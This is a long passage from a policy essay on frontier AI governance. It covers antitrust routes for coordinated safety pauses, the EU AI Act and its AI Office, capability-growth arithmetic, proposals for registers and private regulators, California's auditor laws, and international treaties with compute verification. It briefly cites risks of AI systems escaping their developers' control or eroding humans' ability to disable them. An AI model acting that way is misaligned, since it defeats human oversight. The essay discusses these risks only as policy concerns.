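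Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes from the companies and people who want an exemption. The Just Security essay comes from the Law Reform Institute, which developed its own legislative proposal. The essay acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry may also keep companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's public models in 2025. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. They could find out easily by taking up Woodward's offer and bringing him a specific plan.

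Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true when a company can fix a fault by itself, but it doesn't address the worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one. "Present law is adequate" can therefore mean either that the law permits a useful pause or that nobody needs one.

Other critics think the companies want a cartel. The American Conservative argues that developers are losing money on training and that a pause would let them cut spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the US government let industries coordinate. From the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which opposes monopolies, is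 milder. He told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that cheaper competitors make the companies vulnerable.

An agreement's terms are better evidence of whether it would harm competition than the sincerity of the people who made it, because honest people can still make an agreement that raises prices and shuts out newcomers. An open-ended limit on training that the largest companies wrote for themselves would be a good tool for a cartel, unlike a pause that starts with a failed test, ends when safeguards pass, and leaves prices alone.

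Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An antitrust exemption would not supply such penalties, since it only permits companies to cooperate.

### Five ways out

Congress and the executive branch could make room for a pause in at least five ways.

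| Route | Who could still sue | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | States, private plaintiffs and later administrations | Companies mainly fear today's federal enforcers |
| Business-review letter | The same | Companies can describe the plan in advance, and officials answer in time |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Anyone who claims that the Act doesn't cover a slowdown | Slowing down serves national defense, and the president agrees |
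| Statutory exemption | Anyone, if the companies acted in bad faith or outside its terms | Congress acts, and the companies then choose to cooperate |
| Binding mandate | Developers who object to the rule | Congress acts, and officials can choose sensible limits and enforce them |

Guidance is the easiest option to issue. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) calls for new guidelines explaining when officials would judge safety work under the rule of reason. Courts might find the guidelines persuasive, but they wouldn't protect a company from private plaintiffs or state antitrust law.

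In a business-review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The process suits an evaluation-based pause because the companies can submit the tests and thresholds before any model fails. Just Security objects that reviews often take months, but officials can go faster when they choose to. In March 2020 the Department and the FTC promised to answer Covid-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

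The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts in November, and they mostly preferred these two routes. Nearly all opposed a special exemption, and several wanted guidance or review letters. One favoured regulating frontier AI in advance, arguing that developers' incentives don't protect the public.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection without a new law. The president can approve a voluntary agreement among companies if he finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement's terms have a defense against both federal and state antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let competitors coordinate medical supplies, whereas a pause would withhold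 products. A delay to keep models away from hostile governments would probably fit the Act better than a delay for alignment research. Approval would also depend on a president who has resisted slowing the industry.

An existing statute on joint research comes close to what developers need. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow such agreements if they address a demonstrated risk and are subject to a time limit and review.

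The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would go further and protect coordinated delays as well as information sharing. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it with two House members on July 23, 2026. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk, which may be hard if the delay also saved it money. The Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risks worse.

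Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In its mid-November survey, the Chamber still treated both an exemption and new guidance as open questions, so neither Congress nor the agencies seem to have settled the matter by then.

A binding mandate avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but, in June, thought it the least likely in the near term. It would also cover developers who refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei himself considers regulation the most effective way to set the pace. The choice between an exemption and a mandate is partly about who decides whether and when to slow down. An exemption leaves that decision to the companies, while a mandate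 gives it to legislators and officials, who answer for the result.

Amodei focused on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if regulators extended the period, before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, and it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests that a company might accept a longer wait if its competitors had to wait too.

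An American mandate would not bind foreign developers unless other governments agreed to a matching pause. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the bipartisan bills for compulsory evaluations or suspensions had become law by late November. Developers can campaign together for such a law without an antitrust exemption. In a 1961 case about railways that had lobbied against truckers, the Supreme Court held that joint lobbying for legislation does not violate the Sherman Act, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor.

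## When rules take longer to make than the technology takes to change

Any mandate for frontier AI takes time to pass and put into practice, and developers keep releasing better models in the meantime. Writers on law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. A parliament relying on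 that advice would have dealt with the dust and overlooked air pollution.

Both sides in the dispute over existing constraints can use these ideas. Supporters of existing arrangements can argue that a new statute may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Supporters of new institutions can reply that courts adapt old law slowly, one case at a time, and that a new regulator needs an early start. Neither argument settles the matter, and an agency designed around the models of 2026 could suit those of 2030 as badly as an older agency would.

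The pacing problem is a better reason to prefer rules that officials can correct quickly, whether at an old body or a new one. Collingridge similarly recommended choices that are easy to reverse, because nobody can foresee the effects of a technology. That advice helps less with catastrophic risks, because people may not survive the mistake to correct it.

### The EU AI Act and the product-safety template

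The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to regulate AI with an existing legal template. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It has no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights, but it can harmonize national rules to keep its single market working. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, based the Act mainly on this power to harmonize, which the EU has used for decades to regulate machines, toys and medical devices.

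Product-safety law in the EU divides regulatory work between public and private bodies. Legislators write broad requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child. Private standards bodies turn these into technical specifications, and the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the specifications complies. Most manufacturers check their own products, but for some riskier products they must hire an outside certifier called a notified body. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order a company to withdraw them.

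In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to treat AI systems as products and sort them by intended use. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and apply most of its requirements to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Most other systems would face few or no new rules.

The template saved a lot of work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that one article of the Act extends the EU's existing system of market inspections to AI systems, because the word "product" in the older regulation now covers them. But at least ten other EU laws may apply to a single AI agent, and its provider has to work out how they fit together.

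Product-safety methods also suit some harms better than others. A toymaker can estimate how often a part will break off and how badly it could hurt a child. It is much harder to quantify the damage to equality when an employer's software quietly favours one group. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two traditions. They also discuss path dependence, the tendency of institutions to reuse the methods they already have. The Act also left practical questions open, such as how the inspection authorities will enforce rights alongside other bodies, and how much weight they will give to the impact assessments that some users of AI must carry out (*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, 2025).

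### Fitting general-purpose models into the Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal. The proposal relied on each system having a specific intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. If a city had built a benefits helpline on a company's language model, the original scheme could have made the city responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even though it could not retrain the model and might not know how it was trained. The developer could have fixed the model but might have had no duty to do so.

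American drafters have made a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a New Mexico bill that would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. This requirement makes sense for a credit score based on income and debts, but not for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added rules for general-purpose models to their versions of the AI Act. Their compromise of December 2023 put these rules in a separate chapter. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information about it to the companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act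 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

So the existing template supplied most of the law but failed for the models that worry people most, and legislators had to invent the missing part. The slow procedure did some good in this case, because legislators hadn't finished the Act and could still change it. If the EU had passed it in early 2022, it would have needed an amending law as soon as chatbots spread.

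### Why the AI Office is part of the Commission

The EU also had to decide who would enforce the new chapter. While Parliament was still working on its version, the two members leading the work proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. Conservative members had resisted an agency because of its cost, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*.

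EU treaty law was another obstacle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to its own supervision and to review by the courts, and may not give an outside body wide discretion over policy. In *Romano* (1981), the Court held that an administrative commission could not adopt acts with the force of law. An independent AI agency could therefore collect documents and check a developer's computing power against a fixed threshold with little legal risk, but a power to decide which models threaten the whole Union would be easier to challenge.

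The Meroni doctrine allows some strong agencies. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's financial-markets authority, to restrict short selling in an emergency, because legislators had set precise conditions for using it. ESMA can also fine credit-rating agencies. The Court might have accepted a strong AI agency too, but legislators would have had to define its powers narrowly, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next models will do.

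An office inside the Commission avoided the problem, because it left the powers with an institution that the treaties already recognize. It was also quick to create. The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision on January 24, 2024, before the Act became law. Under that decision, the Office belongs to the Commission's digital department and follows the department's annual management plan.

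In return, the EU gave up having an independent regulator. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, point out that the Office has no legal personality and advises the Commission rather than issuing binding decisions itself. Outsiders may find it hard to see how that advice shaped a decision, which would make the decision harder to challenge. Novelli and colleagues would prefer a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more arm's-length agencies. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, worries that enforcement could be biased in either direction, and has asked whether an independent agency should take over the Commission's powers under the AI Act and two other digital laws.

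### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a compromise | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties, with fines | 63 |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | 75 |
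| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The existing template therefore caused some of the delay, because companies were waiting for private standards bodies to spell out what the Act required, and those bodies had never written standards for much of it.

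The Commission also wanted the Omnibus to centralize more enforcement in the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and others resisted, arguing that this would weaken national regulators. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, one Council negotiating draft no longer required the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, and instead only allowed it to investigate. Still, the EU passed the whole amendment in about eight months. Its procedures can be fast when governments agree, although here they agreed mainly on postponements.

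The gap before enforcement mattered in the spring of 2026, after news of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. When Commissioner Henna Virkkunen was asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on such models, she answered that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access in the meantime. Until August, the EU depended on the company's goodwill, five years after the Commission had proposed the law.

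### How much models can change in two years

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has a widely used measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people doing a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, and recent growth has been faster. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was doubling about every four months.

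If the length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). The AI Act entered into force 24 months before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. At four months per doubling, that is six doublings:

2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64.

A doubling time of seven months gives about three and a half doublings, or a factor of about 11. If a model could handle 15-minute tasks at the start, its successor would handle 16-hour tasks at the faster rate, or tasks of a little under three hours at the slower one. Over the full 63 months from proposal to enforcement, even the slower rate gives nine doublings, a factor of about 500.

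Given these figures, legislators can't assume that the models available when they debate a law will resemble the ones it ends up regulating. But the figures don't show that the need for regulation grew 64-fold, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and related fields, and a model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Danger depends on particular abilities, who has access to them and how well people can defend themselves. A model might learn to help with a biological weapon without becoming much better at long programming tasks. METR also calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody can currently measure whether the trend has continued at the frontier.

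The legal gap was also shorter than 24 months, because developers had duties under the Act for the second half of that period, even though the Commission could not yet fine them. And as AI progresses, some rules become outdated much faster than others. A list of required tests or a threshold for computing power can be out of date within a year, while a duty to report serious incidents is as useful for a model that works alone for a week as for one that works for an hour.

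### Rules that officials can revise

Legislators can deal with this by putting the lasting duties in the statute and letting another body adjust the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 computing threshold by a delegated act, which supplements or amends minor parts of a statute and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Novelli and colleagues consider this flexibility essential because the threshold is quickly becoming outdated.

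They also expect well-funded developers to use appeals to delay the stricter duties. The retailers Zalando and Amazon contested their classification as very large platforms under another EU law, and the EU's General Court took more than two years to reject Zalando's case. But a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend a Commission decision, so a developer would usually have to comply while its case was pending.

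In September 2024, when the UK government was planning a frontier AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommended leaving thresholds, testing methods and reporting formats to expert bodies, and advised the government not to rush. Two years later, a government update on AI still listed no frontier AI bill, and delegation saves time only after a legislature has passed a law authorizing it.

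Delegation also moves decisions away from elected legislators. This is easy to defend for the format of a report, but harder for a threshold that determines which companies the law covers. The veto in the AI Act is a reasonable compromise, since Parliament can stop a change it dislikes without debating every change it accepts.

Other tools force legislators or regulators to look at a rule again:

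- A review date obliges officials to reconsider a rule. The AI Act makes the Commission consider every year whether to amend its lists of high-risk and banned uses. Nobody has to act on the result.
- A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This protects people from a rule that has outlived its purpose, but it also lets opponents kill a useful one by doing nothing. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004.
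- A sandbox lets companies try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one.

Evidence on these tools is thin, and most of it comes from other fields. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. That suggests sandboxes help companies attract investors, but it doesn't show that customers were safer or that regulators wrote better rules because of what they learned. These sandboxes are also designed for small firms to try a product on a few customers, and frontier models aren't released that way.

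### Hadfield's legal infrastructure

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, thinks that debate over the content of AI rules has crowded out the prior question of how governments will produce rules at all. She rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, and she argues that no established science predicts how the models will behave. Governments therefore can't write detailed requirements, so they leave the details to industry. Hadfield sees a technical deficit, because nobody knows which tests are adequate, and a democratic one, because companies end up deciding how much risk is acceptable.

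Her simplest proposal is a national register of frontier models, which she first suggested with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Before deploying a model in the country, a developer would confidentially tell the government the model's size, the data and computing power used to build it, how the developer had tested it, and what it knew about the risks. The model would not have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and the law would then require commercial customers to stop using the model.

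Registering models would require a new statute, but governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices. Registration helps with Collingridge's dilemma because it gives officials information early without committing them to a particular remedy. But suspending a registration has much the same effect as revoking a licence, so the statute would need the same safeguards as a licensing law. A register of deployed models also would not have included the internal research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

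Hadfield also wants governments to register AI agents. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can look up where to serve legal papers, but someone who deals with an autonomous agent may not know who is behind it. Under her proposal, the law would tie each agent to an accountable person or business, or might eventually let the agent itself hold assets and be a party to lawsuits. This would make existing law easier to use, whichever liability rules a country chooses.

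Her most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in private regulators. It works in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. One of Hadfield's examples is that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do.
2. Private firms design tests and safety requirements that are meant to achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
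3. Each AI developer has to hire one of these firms and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks whether the firms are achieving the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that aren't.

Competition is meant to draw money and talent into inventing better ways to test and control AI. The nearest American precedent is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and some scholars think it has become much like a government agency.

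### Whether the developers would capture their regulators

One objection is that a private regulator would depend on the companies it regulates for its income, so a developer that disliked one regulator's tests could hire a more lenient one. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract customers, and sees some benefit in this because it would encourage them to find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome. She replies that a regulator would lose its entire market share if the government found that it had failed or taken bribes, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose it. Public regulators also face pressures, including campaign donations, the hope of a job in industry and budgets that politicians control. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely under her system, and may well be less likely.

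This reply depends on the government's ability to detect failure, and Hadfield acknowledges that the regulatory model's integrity rests entirely on it. For self-driving cars, officials could compare accident rates. Nobody can observe the rate at which terrorists build pathogens with a particular AI model, because the event is so rare and one occurrence could be a disaster. To judge whether a firm's biological tests were good enough, officials would need much of the scientific knowledge that they lack and that private regulators are hired to supply.

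A private regulator also has to believe that it could lose its licence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The three largest agencies kept their official recognition afterwards. Private regulators of frontier AI would have even fewer customers than the agencies had for mortgage ratings. There are perhaps half a dozen large developers, so a regulator that offended one might lose a sixth of its possible clients, and there might not be enough work to support several competing regulators.

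Changing who chooses and pays auditors can reduce their conflict of interest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The result supports Hadfield's claim that private inspectors can work, but it counts against letting developers choose them. The new system also depended on readings that somebody else could check.

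### What California enacted

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Governor Newsom signed both on September 9. One of them, SB 813, looks like a first step toward Hadfield's market, but legislators removed its strongest parts before passing it. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil liability for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission.

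Instead, the bill gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. A verifier must show expertise and independence. The company being assessed may pay the verifier, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

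AB 1405 regulates the auditors more strictly. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against whistleblowers. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. An earlier version would have started two years sooner and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The agency estimated that a July 2025 draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

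| Part of Hadfield's market | California's laws |
|---|---|
| Government sets the outcomes | No |
| Government approves private firms | Yes, under SB 813 |
| Developers must hire one | No |
| Firms can lose their approval | Yes, under both laws |
| Company chooses and pays the firm | Yes |

Senator Jerry McNerney's office accurately calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Its main incentive is that a developer with a good audit may do better in court. That could persuade cautious companies to take part, but probably not the ones that most need checking. Even compulsory audits can fail if companies have too much say over whether the rule applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring bias audits of some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many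 of the others were breaking the law, because it gave employers so much discretion over whether their software was covered.

There is no evidence yet on whether California's laws work, because neither scheme has started. Criteria for verifiers may arrive almost 16 months after Newsom signed the law, and compulsory registration nearly 28 months after. If METR's measure doubles every four months, it would double about seven times during the longer wait. The delay would matter less if the agency used the time to test its criteria on volunteers, and the statute already requires it to revise them as the technology changes. Legislators could later require frontier developers to hire a designated verifier assigned by the state, which by then would have a list of approved firms to choose from.

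## Proposals that depend on new international institutions

California's legislature can require AI auditors to register, but like every legislature, it can't send them into a data center in another country. Some people who fear the most capable models therefore want governments to create an international body that would set limits on AI development and check that everyone follows them.

### The argument for a new body

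The case for such a body runs:

1. The worst risks from frontier AI cross borders.
2. No existing international body can verify or enforce limits on AI development.
3. If only some countries set limits, developers will move to other countries, or rivals there will race ahead.
4. So governments need a new international body to verify and enforce limits.

Premise 1 holds for engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control. It doesn't hold for biased hiring software, which a national regulator can deal with alone.

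Several international organizations publish principles or voluntary standards for AI, but none today has a right to enter a data center. But governments may not need a new organization to check compliance with an agreement, because they can sometimes watch each other directly. Under the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and intelligence services.

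Premise 3 combines the fear that developers would move abroad with the fear of a race. Moving would be hard for a frontier developer, which needs enormous data centers and chips that only a few companies can make. The fear of a race is more serious. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that international cooperation may be unnecessary for a while if the United States protects its lead with strict chip controls and very strong security around its models. The federal government could then control frontier development through domestic law. The argument for a new body therefore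 gets stronger as the American lead shrinks.

### Seven kinds of institution

People who call for a new institution can mean very different things. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate of what each model would need from governments.

| What the body would do | Existing example | What governments would have to contribute |
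|---|---|---|
| Establish what scientists agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Money and experts |
| Build political agreement and set norms | G7 | Time at meetings |
| Coordinate national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization | Changes to domestic law |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | Access for inspectors |
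| Stabilize a system and respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Quick sharing of sensitive information |
| Do research jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A shared budget and shared results |
| Distribute benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Money or technology for others |

An "IPCC for AI" would require far less of governments than an "IAEA for AI", but even a scientific panel is hard to create. France and Canada planned one on the IPCC's model in 2018, but their plan turned into the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos point out that governments founded the IPCC after almost two decades of joint scientific assessments. Scientists agree less about the risks of AI than climate scientists did about warming, and companies hold much of the data.

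Maas and Villalobos also warn that people who copy organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing organizations, and the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, more than a licensing statute needs. In 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that the United States had helped negotiate.

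### An agency backed by control of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) builds his design on domestic law. Each member state would regulate training runs above a computing threshold, at first by requiring notice and later perhaps approval. An International AI Agency would harmonize these rules, monitor whether members applied them, and help members share in the benefits of AI.

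The agency would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and followed them. Later it could monitor chips remotely, using methods that show how heavily a company is using them without revealing what they are computing. Finally, inspectors would visit only the largest data centers and examine random racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Limiting inspections in this way should protect trade secrets. Fear of losing such secrets has stopped inspections before, when American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

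Belfield expects the members to be American allies, probably without China. The United States and China distrust each other, China objects to American controls on chip exports, and the allies fear Chinese espionage.

States would comply because they want chips. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the new agency had found compliant. A state couldn't easily prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within years or even months. The supply of chips is also easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many of the steps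 in making an advanced chip can be performed by only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could start the scheme.

The same pressure would encourage excluded states to smuggle chips or build their own industries. An agency without China could reassure the allies about one another, but it wouldn't end the race with China, and ending that race is the main reason to want an international body. Belfield replies that present export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would let it back in if it accepted verification. That is a fair answer to the charge of hostility, but it leaves open what an American president should do about Chinese developers in the meantime.

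Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more and more computing power, and says that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if it didn't. He also assumes political will, although his gradual approach makes this less obvious. In September 2024, when he wrote, President Biden's reporting order was still in force, and governments were using a series of AI summits to agree on safety thresholds. Belfield planned to build the agency on both. President Trump revoked the order four months later, and in February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. A gradual plan can recover from a setback like this, but it needs willing governments at every step, over what he says may be years or decades.

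### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the new-institutions approach much further. They ask what would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. In their draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join, and the two countries form its first executive council.

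The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which would need its approval, and would not regulate smaller ones. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers had already exceeded the proposed limit with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

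Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A little arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a realistic assumption, then 16 chips would reach the banned level after

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

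or about five years. A thousand hidden chips would get there in a month. The coalition would therefore have to find nearly all the chips that companies have already bought, as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, compulsory reporting, electricity records, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

Scher and colleagues would also have the coalition forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. They want this ban because, according to an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a developer could build it without breaking the limit. They think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden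 research, so inspectors could check on it through interviews and whistleblower programs.

In the United States, this part would raise First Amendment problems, as Scher warned in a legal study with Mark. A treaty wouldn't solve them, because treaties can't override the Constitution.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry would lose money, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But that figure comes from surveys and public statements by people who have no track record of predicting such events. It is also an estimate of the risk if development continues. A leader comparing the options would also need to know how much danger would remain under the treaty,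 from secret projects or from fighting over enforcement, and how long the treaty would last.

"An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (November 2025) admits that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and suggests starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. Delay is a particular problem for this plan because it aims to stop development before AI systems can automate AI research. If such systems already exist, according to the paper, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which means more intrusive inspections. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, the agreement may already need stricter rules than the draft contains.

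### What inspectors could verify

Both designs depend on verification, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if each were ready to spend billions of dollars evading the rules. They assume political will like that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, "but globally". Their ratings describe what engineers could build if governments were that determined, so they are not evidence that governments will be.

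They rate a method "high" if it faces no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably invent what is missing in a year. Many of the methods would take thousands of people to implement, which they assume governments would find easy. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

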